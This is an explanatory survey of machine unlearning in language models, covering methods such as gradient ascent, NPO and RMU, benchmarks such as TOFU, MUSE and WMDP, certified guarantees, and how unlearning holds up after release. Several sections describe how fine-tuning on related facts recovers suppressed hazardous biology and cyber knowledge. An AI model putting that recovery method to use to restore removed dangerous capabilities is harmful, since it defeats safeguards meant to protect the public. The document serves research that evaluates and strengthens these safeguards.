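# Whether machine unlearning lasts after a language model is released, fine-tuned, compressed or shared

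## What unlearning is, and what happens to a model after release

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers took it up in the 2010s, largely in response to European privacy law, and have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer may find the knowledge gone when testing a model on the day of unlearning, but it may reappear months later, after other people have trained the model further, compressed it or combined it with other models.

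### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the text it produces. Models used in unlearning experiments often have about seven billion weights. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. At each step, the computer measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. This procedure is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller collection of text, starting from already trained weights.

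Training does not store each fact in a separate place, so developers cannot delete one from a model the way Google could remove links from its index when people asked it to delete information about them (Liu, 2024, *Machine Unlearning in 2024*). The clean solution is to delete the unwanted text from the training data and train again. Researchers use the resulting retrained model as the standard for judging cheaper methods. Developers seldom retrain, because training is too expensive to repeat for every request. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* adds that finding the text to delete is also a large job. For example, someone would have to find every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. An older method, SISA, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*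 (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that SISA does not help with models that have already been trained in the ordinary way.

Most methods therefore start with the finished model, called the original model, and fine-tune it into an unlearned model that should behave as the retrained one would. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains the examples or facts the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which contains examples of what it should still know.

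### Three reasons to make a model forget

Models can memorize social security numbers and passages of novels, and they may be able to help someone build a biological weapon. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives all three as reasons for unlearning.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and early unlearning research grew out of the difficulty of applying that right to trained models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about it. That person gains little from a deletion that lasts only until the model's next update. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of successive requests, in which Alice asks for deletion under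 GDPR and Bob asks 31 days later. On the paper's reading, the developer has 30 days for each request, so it must unlearn Alice's data first and then unlearn Bob's from the altered model without undoing Alice's deletion.

Copyrighted text raises a similar problem. Authors and programmers have sued AI companies over training data, and a court or a settlement might require a company to remove a book from its model. Liu groups this with personal data as "access revocation", where the owner wants back data that were borrowed, perhaps without permission. Copyright lasts for decades, so removing the book does little for its owner if routine fine-tuning can bring the text back.

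Usually no owner asks for hazardous knowledge to be removed. The developer wants a model that cannot help with a pathogen or a cyberattack even when a user gets past its refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning offers this where refusal training does not, because an unlearned model lacks the knowledge even if a user tricks it into answering. Liu thinks developers can be more lenient here than with legal deletion, since no statute requires proof and people already deploy models they consider sufficiently safe. That seems right about proof, but the durability requirement is arguably the hardest of the three to meet, because an attacker is trying to recover the knowledge and needs to succeed only once.

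### The common objective

Most of these fine-tuning methods minimize some version of one formula:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model does worse on the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model keeps its performance on the retain set, or stays close to the original model there. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Without a retain loss, a useless model could solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten the forget set perfectly. Both losses describe the model only at the end of unlearning, so they don't constrain how further training would change it.

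**Gradient ascent** defines the forget loss by reversing ordinary training. For a question x and its true answer y, it minimizes the average of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. This quantity has no lower bound, so the updates continue at full strength after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance then drops quickly to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

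**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their repair. It comes from a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the preferred ones left out and the forget set in the role of the rejected ones:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here π_orig is the original model's probability and β is a positive number the developer chooses. Once the probability of an answer has fallen far below its original level, the fraction is close to zero and that example almost stops affecting the weights. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. In the paper's theory, the model drifts toward collapse exponentially more slowly for larger β.

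**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues introduced, works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. At one chosen layer it pushes the activations for every token of the forget set toward a single random vector, scaled up so that later layers have difficulty using them:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\,\right]$$

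where h(t) is the activation at token t, u the random direction and c the scale. The retain loss holds activations on the retain set to their original values. Only three layers change, and Li and colleagues themselves remark that RMU perhaps obfuscates the knowledge more than it unlearns it. That is the difference between suppression, where the weights still hold the knowledge, and removal, where they no longer do.

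Researchers still usually compare newer methods with these three. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists gradient ascent among the most widely adopted methods, and *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) describes RMU similarly.

### The test beds: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) identifies TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most cited and used benchmarks in the field. TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on new material and then have it unlearn part of that material, while WMDP starts from models as their makers published them. This difference determines what researchers can compare an unlearned model with.

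TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the authors so that no model could have learned the same facts in earlier training. They fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. The retrained model used for comparison is a fresh copy of the same starting model, fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train a language model from scratch. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. A statistical test compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models. Its p-value is the *forget quality*, and a high value means the test found no significant difference between the two models. A separate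 score, model utility, combines performance on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on facts about the world.

The first results were poor. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tested had a p-value as high as 0.05, even when the model had only two authors to forget, and on larger forget sets the models with high forget quality were no longer usable. A few months later, NPO did better and got reasonable results when forgetting half of the authors.

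MUSE uses two sets of real text. One consists of BBC news articles published after August 2023. In the other, the Harry Potter novels are the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopedia are the retain set. Lee and colleagues measure what the text's owner would care about: whether the model repeats passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that it was trained on them. They also measure what the company running the model would care about: performance on retained material and the effects of larger forget sets and successive unlearning requests.

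The news results show why unlearning should be compared with a retrained model. On questions about the forget set, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the right answer, the original model got 63.9 and the retrained model 33.1. A model that never saw an article can still get part of an answer right, so the target is the retrained model's score rather than zero. NPO alone scored zero on the forget set, but it also scored zero on the retain set, which means it had wrecked the model. With a retain loss added, NPO scored 40.5 on the retain set, against 55.0 for the retrained model, but its score on the forget set rose to 54.6. In that same run, the model had almost stopped repeating the articles word for word, even though it could still answer questions about much of their content.

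The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its makers could not publish questions about the most dangerous material, so they wrote questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. A low score is meant to indicate that the model also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. The unlearning method does not have access to the questions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the forget sets were biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses much the same arrangement.

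RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though it also lost a good deal of ordinary knowledge about virology and computer security. Nobody is going to retrain Zephyr from the start without the dangerous biology, so the nearest substitute for a retrained model's score is the 25% expected from guessing. Later work disputes how well any of these scores reflects the knowledge that remains in the weights.

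### One model after unlearning

Suppose a developer has trained a model with seven billion weights and made it unlearn one person's private details and some virology knowledge. Before release, the developer has the training data, the forget set and the original model, and if the result is poor, it can start over with a different α or delay the release.

A developer may serve the model through an interface. Users send and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities, but never get the weights. The developer can filter requests, close accounts and replace the model quickly. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the interface. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. Li and colleagues propose unlearning after the customer's training and before anyone uses the resulting model. They also suggest serving the unlearned model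 to the public and the original to approved virologists and security researchers. The developer would then have to protect the original as well.

The developer may instead publish the model as open weights, which anyone can download and pass on. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. The developer chooses the state of the weights at release and can attach a licence. It can later remove the file from its own page, but not the copies people have already made. The filters on the developer's servers don't come with the weights. This is no longer a concern only for weak models, because advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

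A clinic downloads the model and fine-tunes it on the clinic's own letters. The clinic may change all the weights or train an adapter, a small set of added weights that it can store and share separately. The developer sees neither the letters nor the fine-tuned model. The clinic may not know that the developer applied unlearning, and without the forget set it would struggle to check whether the forgotten material was still gone.

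Next, someone wants to run the model on a laptop. The model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Quantization shrinks it by rounding every weight to one of a small number of values, so that each weight takes fewer bits to store. This can be done without any training. The developer could test and publish its own quantized version, but it cannot control which versions others make or which rounding schemes they choose.

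Another user merges the clinic's model with a second one by combining their weights, often by averaging them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the main condition for this to work is that all the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Its experiments considered 27 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B from the sharing site Hugging Face. The user chooses which models to merge and in what proportions, and doesn't have to tell the original developer.

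These steps can come in any order, and each can produce a file that someone uploads for others to use. A derived model is one that starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, quantized or merged, as defined in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lines of fine-tuned descendants. A developer can trace its own model's descendants only as far as their makers name the parent. If a second person asks for deletion, the developer can unlearn again and publish a new version, but everyone who holds a descendant of the old one decides whether to switch.

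## What it means for knowledge to be gone

Suppose one web page in a model's training data gives the birthplace of Ilona Varga, an invented private individual, as Szeged, Hungary, and no other text in the data mentions her. Varga asks the developer to delete the page, and the developer runs an unlearning method and publishes the resulting weights. Whether the fact is gone can depend on which of three standards the developer applies.

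The easiest standard to meet is *silence*, which means that the model no longer states the fact. A tester asks where Varga was born, perhaps in several wordings, and the model never mentions Szeged. A model that refuses to answer or produces gibberish passes. A WMDP score near 25% is evidence only of silence.

*Matching behaviour* means that the unlearned model acts like the retrained one. The retrained model's training data left out the page but included many Hungarian names, so it might give Budapest the highest probability and Szeged 1%. The unlearned model should then give Szeged about 1% too. If it gives Szeged one chance in a billion and leaves Debrecen and Pécs where they were, it will almost never output Szeged, but it fails this standard. The failure matters because anyone who can see the token probabilities could find the answer by looking for the city with an oddly low one. TOFU's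 forget quality metric tests for matching behaviour.

*Matching weights* is the most demanding standard. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two retraining runs end with different weights, and there is no single retrained model for the unlearned one to match. The standard therefore compares probabilities. Across all the random choices, unlearning should produce any given kind of weights about as often as retraining would. Because this is a property of the procedure, nobody can check it from a single downloaded file. A procedure that matches weights also matches behaviour, because the weights determine the behaviour. But a procedure can match behaviour without matching weights, and this difference matters most once other people start changing the model.

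### A guarantee on the weights

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, put this standard into a form close to the one that researchers still use. They borrowed it from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Let W_u be the weights that unlearning produces, and W_r the weights from a reference procedure that never had the forget set. The method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights,

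$$P[W_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[W_r \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P[W_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[W_u \in S] + \delta$$

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small amount by which a probability may exceed that limit. When both are zero, the distributions are identical, which *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference, calls exact unlearning. δ has to be very small because a procedure that returned the original model unchanged once in 100,000 runs, and a properly retrained model otherwise, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

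Papers differ on the reference procedure. The obvious choice is plain retraining. Sekhari and colleagues instead retrain the model and then run their unlearning procedure on it with nothing to delete. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) accepts any procedure that does not see the forget set, even one that discards the model and returns all zeros. Its certificate therefore limits what remains of the forget set but does not show that the model is still useful.

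For a released model, the attraction of the definition is that later processing cannot weaken it. Let g be whatever someone does next, such as rounding the weights, fine-tuning them on unrelated letters, or asking a question and sampling an answer. The step g may use outside data and random choices, written z, as long as z is independent of the developer's weights. Fix z for the moment. For any set T of outcomes, let S_z be the set of weights that g turns into an outcome in T. Then

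$$P[g(W_u,z)\in T] = P[W_u \in S_z] \le e^{\varepsilon}P[W_r \in S_z] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}P[g(W_r,z)\in T] + \delta$$

When z is random, averaging over it gives the same inequality, and swapping W_u and W_r gives the inequality in the other direction. The processed model therefore satisfies the definition with the same ε and δ. A chain of processing steps can be treated as a single g, so the same ε and δ hold for a chain of any length.

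Suppose the retrained model would answer "Szeged" 1% of the time after a year of quantization and fine-tuning by strangers. With ε = 0.5, the unlearned model, put through the same steps, would give that answer at most e^0.5 × 1%, or about 1.65%, of the time, plus δ. If δ is negligible, the second inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.61%. At ε = 1, the upper bound is about 2.7%. Once ε exceeds about 4.6, the upper bound passes 100%, and the guarantee no longer rules out a model that states the fact almost every time.

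### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof allows the model to relearn the fact from later data. If the clinic's letters mention Varga's birthplace, fine-tuning on them will teach it. The inequality still holds, but it compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that was fine-tuned on the same letters, and both may state the fact 90% of the time. A small ε ensures that the unlearned model has no real advantage over a model that never saw the page. In that sense the definition captures removal, because the model can regain the knowledge only through new training on it.

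The guarantee also depends on the developer having found all the relevant text. If a second page about Varga had stayed in the retain set, the retrained model would have learned her birthplace, and a perfect imitation of that model would retain it too. This problem is worse for hazardous knowledge, because the biology papers in a forget set are examples of a subject, not a complete list of the text the model learned it from. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish between forgetting named training examples and forgetting a topic, and their certificate applies only to the examples.

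The proof also doesn't cover an observer who kept the original model, because that model depends on the forget set and on the same training run. That observer can ask the original model where Varga was born. Even without knowing what to ask, they may be able to work out what the developer deleted by comparing the original model with the unlearned one, as in attacks cited in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026).

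The largest practical gap is that developers of large language models trained in the ordinary way have no such certificate to offer. The unlearning algorithm in *Remember What You Want to Forget* requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. Koloskova and colleagues developed a method without that requirement. It continues training on the retain set while clipping the updates or the weights to a maximum size and adding random noise at each step. The noise gradually masks the differences between the original model and one trained without the forget set.

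The difficulty with certified unlearning is the amount of noise it requires. The simplest method adds noise once, to the finished weights. Under the formula in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight must have a standard deviation almost ten times the maximum length allowed for the entire vector of weights. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount added in each, but the total disturbance still grows with the number of weights. The paper's main experiments used image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. A seven-billion-weight model is about 350,000 times larger than the bigger of these, and the paper lists scaling as a limitation. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, still called the approach impractical because of the loss of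 accuracy. In their experiments, also on image classifiers, adding noise to one block of weights at a time helped preserve accuracy.

A developer could instead train with differential privacy from the start, which limits the influence of every example in advance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes DP2Unlearning, a method for language models that builds on this to get formal guarantees. But the survey also notes that a deployed model trained without differential privacy cannot gain it later, and that the noise added during training makes large models worse. The guarantee also weakens as more examples need deleting. When Koloskova and colleagues tried differential privacy on a set of images in 100 categories, accuracy never passed 20%, even with the guarantee relaxed to ε = 50. Their own method reached 60% with ε = 1.

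Better engineering may not close the gap entirely. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) considers unlearning methods that are proven to work for every possible training algorithm. One such algorithm could train normally but return all zeros whenever the data contain a particular marker example. In one deletion request, the data lack the marker, and the developer deletes Varga's page from the trained model. In another, the data include the marker, so the developer starts from all zeros and deletes both the marker and the page. The same data remain in both cases, so the proof requires both results to be close to the same reference, and therefore to each other. This means the method must do about as well from an empty model as from a trained one.

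With ε = 1, applying the definition twice allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e², about 7.4. If such a method almost always reaches a given accuracy when it starts from the trained model, it must also reach that accuracy at least about 13% of the time when it starts from all zeros. Gunn calls such methods "essentially re-training in disguise". The measurements by Koloskova and colleagues roughly fit that description. In the run they plot, the noisy steps cut accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary training on the retain set then restored it. The method reached 40% accuracy on a standard image set in 10 passes through the data, while retraining needed 18. On the 100-category images, with a ready-made feature extractor, it needed 32 passes and retraining needed 34. Gunn's argument does not rule out methods that need less computation and whose proofs rely on how a particular model was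 trained.

Commonly used unlearning methods have a large ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues estimated lower bounds on ε for several methods, using an image set and Shakespeare's text. They repeatedly trained a model on data that included a random half of a set of candidate batches, unlearned that half, and tried to guess from the unlearned model alone which batches had been in it. The better the guesses, the larger ε must be. For uncertified methods, including gradient ascent on the forget set, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 to 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, a guarantee at that level is meaningless in practice. For certified methods the lower bounds were very small, which is consistent with the proofs for those methods but does not itself prove that their ε is small.

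*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) argues that certificates based on a model's weights can overstate the real privacy risk, since two models may have different weights without anyone being able to extract more from one than from the other. This argument is reasonable for a model behind an interface, whose users see only text, but weaker for a published model, because its holders can train, prune or inspect the weights in ways the developer did not anticipate.

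### The same outputs, different weights

Without a certificate, developers usually aim to match the retrained model's behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what an almost perfect match would achieve. They trained small models from scratch, so they had a real retrained model to imitate, which developers of large models lack.

The language experiment aimed to remove a model's knowledge of Korean. The original model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The retrained model had the same design but was trained only on the English tokens. A parallel experiment used models with 300 million weights, where the original model had learned all four arithmetic operations and the retrained model had learned only addition and subtraction.

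Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate the retrained model's outputs, on both the forgotten material and the rest. One student started from the original model's weights, the other from random weights. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical. The loss fell almost to zero for both students. A tester comparing outputs on the forgotten material could barely have told either student from a model that had never learned Korean.

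The researchers then trained all three models on the forgotten material for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens in the Korean case. They repeated this at ten learning rates (which set the size of each change to the weights) and every five steps recorded the best result any rate had achieved so far. The student that started from the original weights recovered the forgotten ability quickly, while the one that started from random weights took much longer, staying close to the retrained model's pace. The same order held at every learning rate, in both Korean and arithmetic.

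The students had the same teacher, the same imitation data and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how quickly they relearned must come from their starting weights. The post-processing proof leads to the same conclusion. Relearning applies the same step g to each model, so if the first student's weights had been distributed almost like the retrained model's, fast recovery would have been almost as rare for it as for the retrained model. Matching behaviour, even this closely, had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

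The first student had also had more total training than the second. The experiment did not include a student that began from a model trained equally long on another language, such as Finnish, so part of the head start might be a general readiness to learn languages rather than leftover Korean. The forgotten material was also half of the original model's training data. A single fact, such as a person's birthplace, might leave a fainter trace, or one that a few training steps could revive just as easily. The experiment does show that near-perfect agreement in outputs is not by itself evidence of removal. It also makes distillation into fresh weights a possible remedy.

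Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, that researchers should judge forgetting partly by how readily a model relearns with minimal guidance, because a model can pass a test of present performance even when a small change to its weights would restore the knowledge. They also derive limits on how much performance such small changes can restore, including for models with an (ε, δ) certificate.

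### Why cheap methods may miss even the behaviour

Lee and colleagues had a retrained model to copy. A developer without one has to hope that the unlearning method arrives at the same behaviour unaided. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that one class of methods cannot do this reliably. They define retrain equivalence over m test inputs, as an average squared distance between the two models' predictions of no more than some tolerance τ:

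$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2 \le \tau$$

Here θ_u and θ_r are the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. The theorem concerns *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when they have no retain loss. Local methods take little compute because they don't use the rest of the training data, but this also means they have no information about the order in which the model learned it. Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safe behaviour, and changing the order of the stages changes the final weights.

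Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression with more weights than examples, a much simpler system in which many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. There are two datasets, A and B. Training on each stage finds the weights θ that minimize

$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the stage's inputs X to its answers y. The second, which includes a positive number μ, penalizes moving away from the previous stage's weights, so earlier training affects the new weights. Two models start with weights of zero and learn A and B in opposite orders. If the data come from continuous distributions, the models end with different weights with probability one.

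Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set, with k examples X_U, answers y_U and step size η. Each step adds (2η/k)X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U, so the difference Δ between their weights after t steps is

$$\Delta_t = (I+M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U$$

The matrix M stretches the difference along the directions that the forget examples span and leaves it unchanged in all others. If the forget examples are linearly independent and there are at least k test inputs, the squared distance between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is a positive average of the stretching rates in M. With ρ = 0.1, fifty further steps multiply that lower bound by nearly 14,000.

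By the triangle inequality, if both models were within a squared distance of τ from the retrained model, they would be within a squared distance of 4τ from each other. If they are farther apart than that, at least one of them is not within τ of the retrained model. A method that treats both histories alike therefore cannot guarantee retrain equivalence for both.

Giving each model its own target, retrained in the same order without the forget set, helps only for a while, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. A more serious limit of the theorem is that gradient ascent on a squared error is unstable whatever the model's history. The error on the forget set grows at every step, so even a single model will move away from any fixed target if the process runs long enough. The theorem gives a number of steps after which failure is certain,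 but it does not show that a short run must fail, and developers use short runs to avoid catastrophic collapse.

Yu and colleagues therefore used experiments to study the first few steps. They took five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four datasets, one after another: general instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. Then they unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original.

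The order of training made a large difference to unlearning. In Llama 3.1 8B, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals and 20 rewordings by 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. In nearly every combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the material to be unlearned had been learned last. Side effects also varied, and in some models the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Two models could start with almost identical predictions and still diverge within a few steps.

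Unlearning one wording of an answer can leave another wording intact. In a small test, Llama 3.2 3B learned two wordings of an unwanted answer and one refusal for each of 40 prompts. The test used a separate model for each of the six possible learning orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the wordings. In the two models that had learned the targeted wording first, the other wording faded too. In the other four, only the targeted wording faded. Testing that wording alone would have made unlearning appear successful in all six models.

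These experiments did not include retrained models, so they show that the unlearned models moved apart but not how far each one was from its target. They also removed trained responses rather than facts like Varga's birthplace. Still, two models that separate this quickly cannot both stay close to the same target, so the linear result seems relevant to real systems, though nobody has proved that it holds for them.

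The theorem does not cover methods that use retain data, methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified methods. RMU and the versions of gradient ascent and NPO with a retain loss use retain data, so the theorem leaves open whether they reach retrain equivalence. Yu and colleagues warn that such methods tend to need more retain data as what the model should keep becomes more complex. For a model trained in stages, they conclude, a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and retrain equivalence. The original developer can look up its training history and keep its data, but someone who wants to remove Varga's page from a merge of two strangers' fine-tuned models usually has neither the history nor the data.

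## Recovery after training on part of the forgotten material

Someone who has only an unlearned model can find out something about its weights by training it further and seeing what it recovers. Lee, Foote and colleagues did this in their Korean experiment, but they trained on the forgotten material itself, so they needed a retrained model to judge how much of the improvement was new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did not need one because they fine-tuned the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others.

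### The held-out-facts test

The tester starts with a list of facts that the original model knows. The facts are independent, so nobody could guess one from the rest. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out whether Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978. The tester splits the list at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V. The developer's method unlearns both parts. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T alone and measures its accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T, or RTT.

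Training on T can bring back V because the developer applied the same unlearning method to both. If that method only made the model less inclined to give such answers, undoing its effect on T may also undo it on V. The result is informative only if T and V are independent, because if T gave away the answers in V, a model with nothing left in its weights could also score well. When they are independent, accuracy well above guessing has to come from knowledge that remained in the weights.

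Deeb and Roger define removal through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

Here Y is the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning method. Their example question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The example compares two worlds that differ only in this date. In each, a developer trains a model and then unlearns the date. If the method removes the answer, the resulting weights have the same distribution in both worlds, so nobody could tell from the weights which world they came from. This is the standard of matching weights, applied to a single answer.

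High accuracy on V shows that the information survived unlearning. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was removed, because this particular training may have failed to recover it. Deeb and Roger note that a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the network might pass the test without removing any of them.

### Three causes of a higher score

Suppose the list has 500 four-choice questions about the birth years of invented people, with 400 in T and 100 in V. The original model gets 90 of the V questions right, both before and after fine-tuning on T. The unlearned model refuses to answer 80 of them and guesses at the other 20, so it gets about 5 right. After fine-tuning on T, it gets 70 right.

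Part of this 65-point rise comes from the model answering again. A model that guessed at every question would score 25, so guessing alone could account for 20 of the points. A tester can remove this effect by making the model pick one of the four options from the start.

Another part may come from what the model learns from T. To measure this, the tester takes a model that never learned any of the birth years and fine-tunes it on the same 400 questions. If that model then gets 31 of the V questions right, perhaps because it has learned that most of these people were born in the middle of the century, that accounts for 6 more points.

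The remaining 39 points come from knowledge still in the unlearned model's weights. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others with 31% success, then k + 0.31(1 − k) = 0.70, so k is about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the original model, so about two thirds of the knowledge survived unlearning. If the V questions had been rewordings of those in T, the never-taught model might have scored 65, and a score of 70 would have been almost no evidence that knowledge had survived.

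Deeb and Roger summarize their results with a simpler number, the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's, both measured after RTT. In the example it is 70/90, or 78%. This is more than two thirds because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Even complete removal would give a recovery rate of 31/90, or 34%.

### The results of 2024

Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Years* contains major events of the 20th century and their dates. The second set comes from MMLU, whose subjects they grouped into ten categories with little overlap, using four for T, one for V and the other five as the retain set. *WMDP-Deduped* contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, after they removed those that test a skill or closely resemble another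 question. A fourth set, *Random Birthdays*, pairs invented names with random years, so they first had to fine-tune the model on these pairs. For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and ordinary training on sentences that state wrong answers. Deeb and Roger tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for both RTT and the final test. They tried six learning rates, each with six passes through T, and kept the best accuracy on V, which slightly inflates every score.

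For the three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Correcting for guessing lowers this figure somewhat. If the original model scores 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the original's margin over guessing. RTT also restored most of the lost accuracy in the copy of Zephyr-7B that the makers of WMDP had unlearned with RMU and published. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, RTT still brought back most of the dates in *Years*.

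On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, models unlearned with those two methods answered fewer than 35% of the V questions correctly. A Llama model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same training, so the unlearned models had recovered little or nothing. Deeb and Roger also checked that RTT can detect hidden birthdays. They fine-tuned the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the knowledge in place. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%.

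This finding corrects an earlier version of the paper, in which RTT also recovered the birthdays. The dataset for that version listed a few names more than once with different years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the authors removed them, and the result reversed for two of the three methods. Their tentative explanation is that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo.

Later work partly supports this. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that handle images as well as text, and finds that unlearning lowers performance much faster on the invented ones, which the models had learned through fine-tuning. This result concerns how quickly models forget, not what returns. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the birthday test in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, with mixed results. In a Llama model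 with eight billion weights, gradient ascent cut accuracy from 99.3% to 23.5%, and RTT raised it back to 87.2%. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy after RTT was no higher than 56% for any of the five methods with reported results, compared with 96.1% for the original model.

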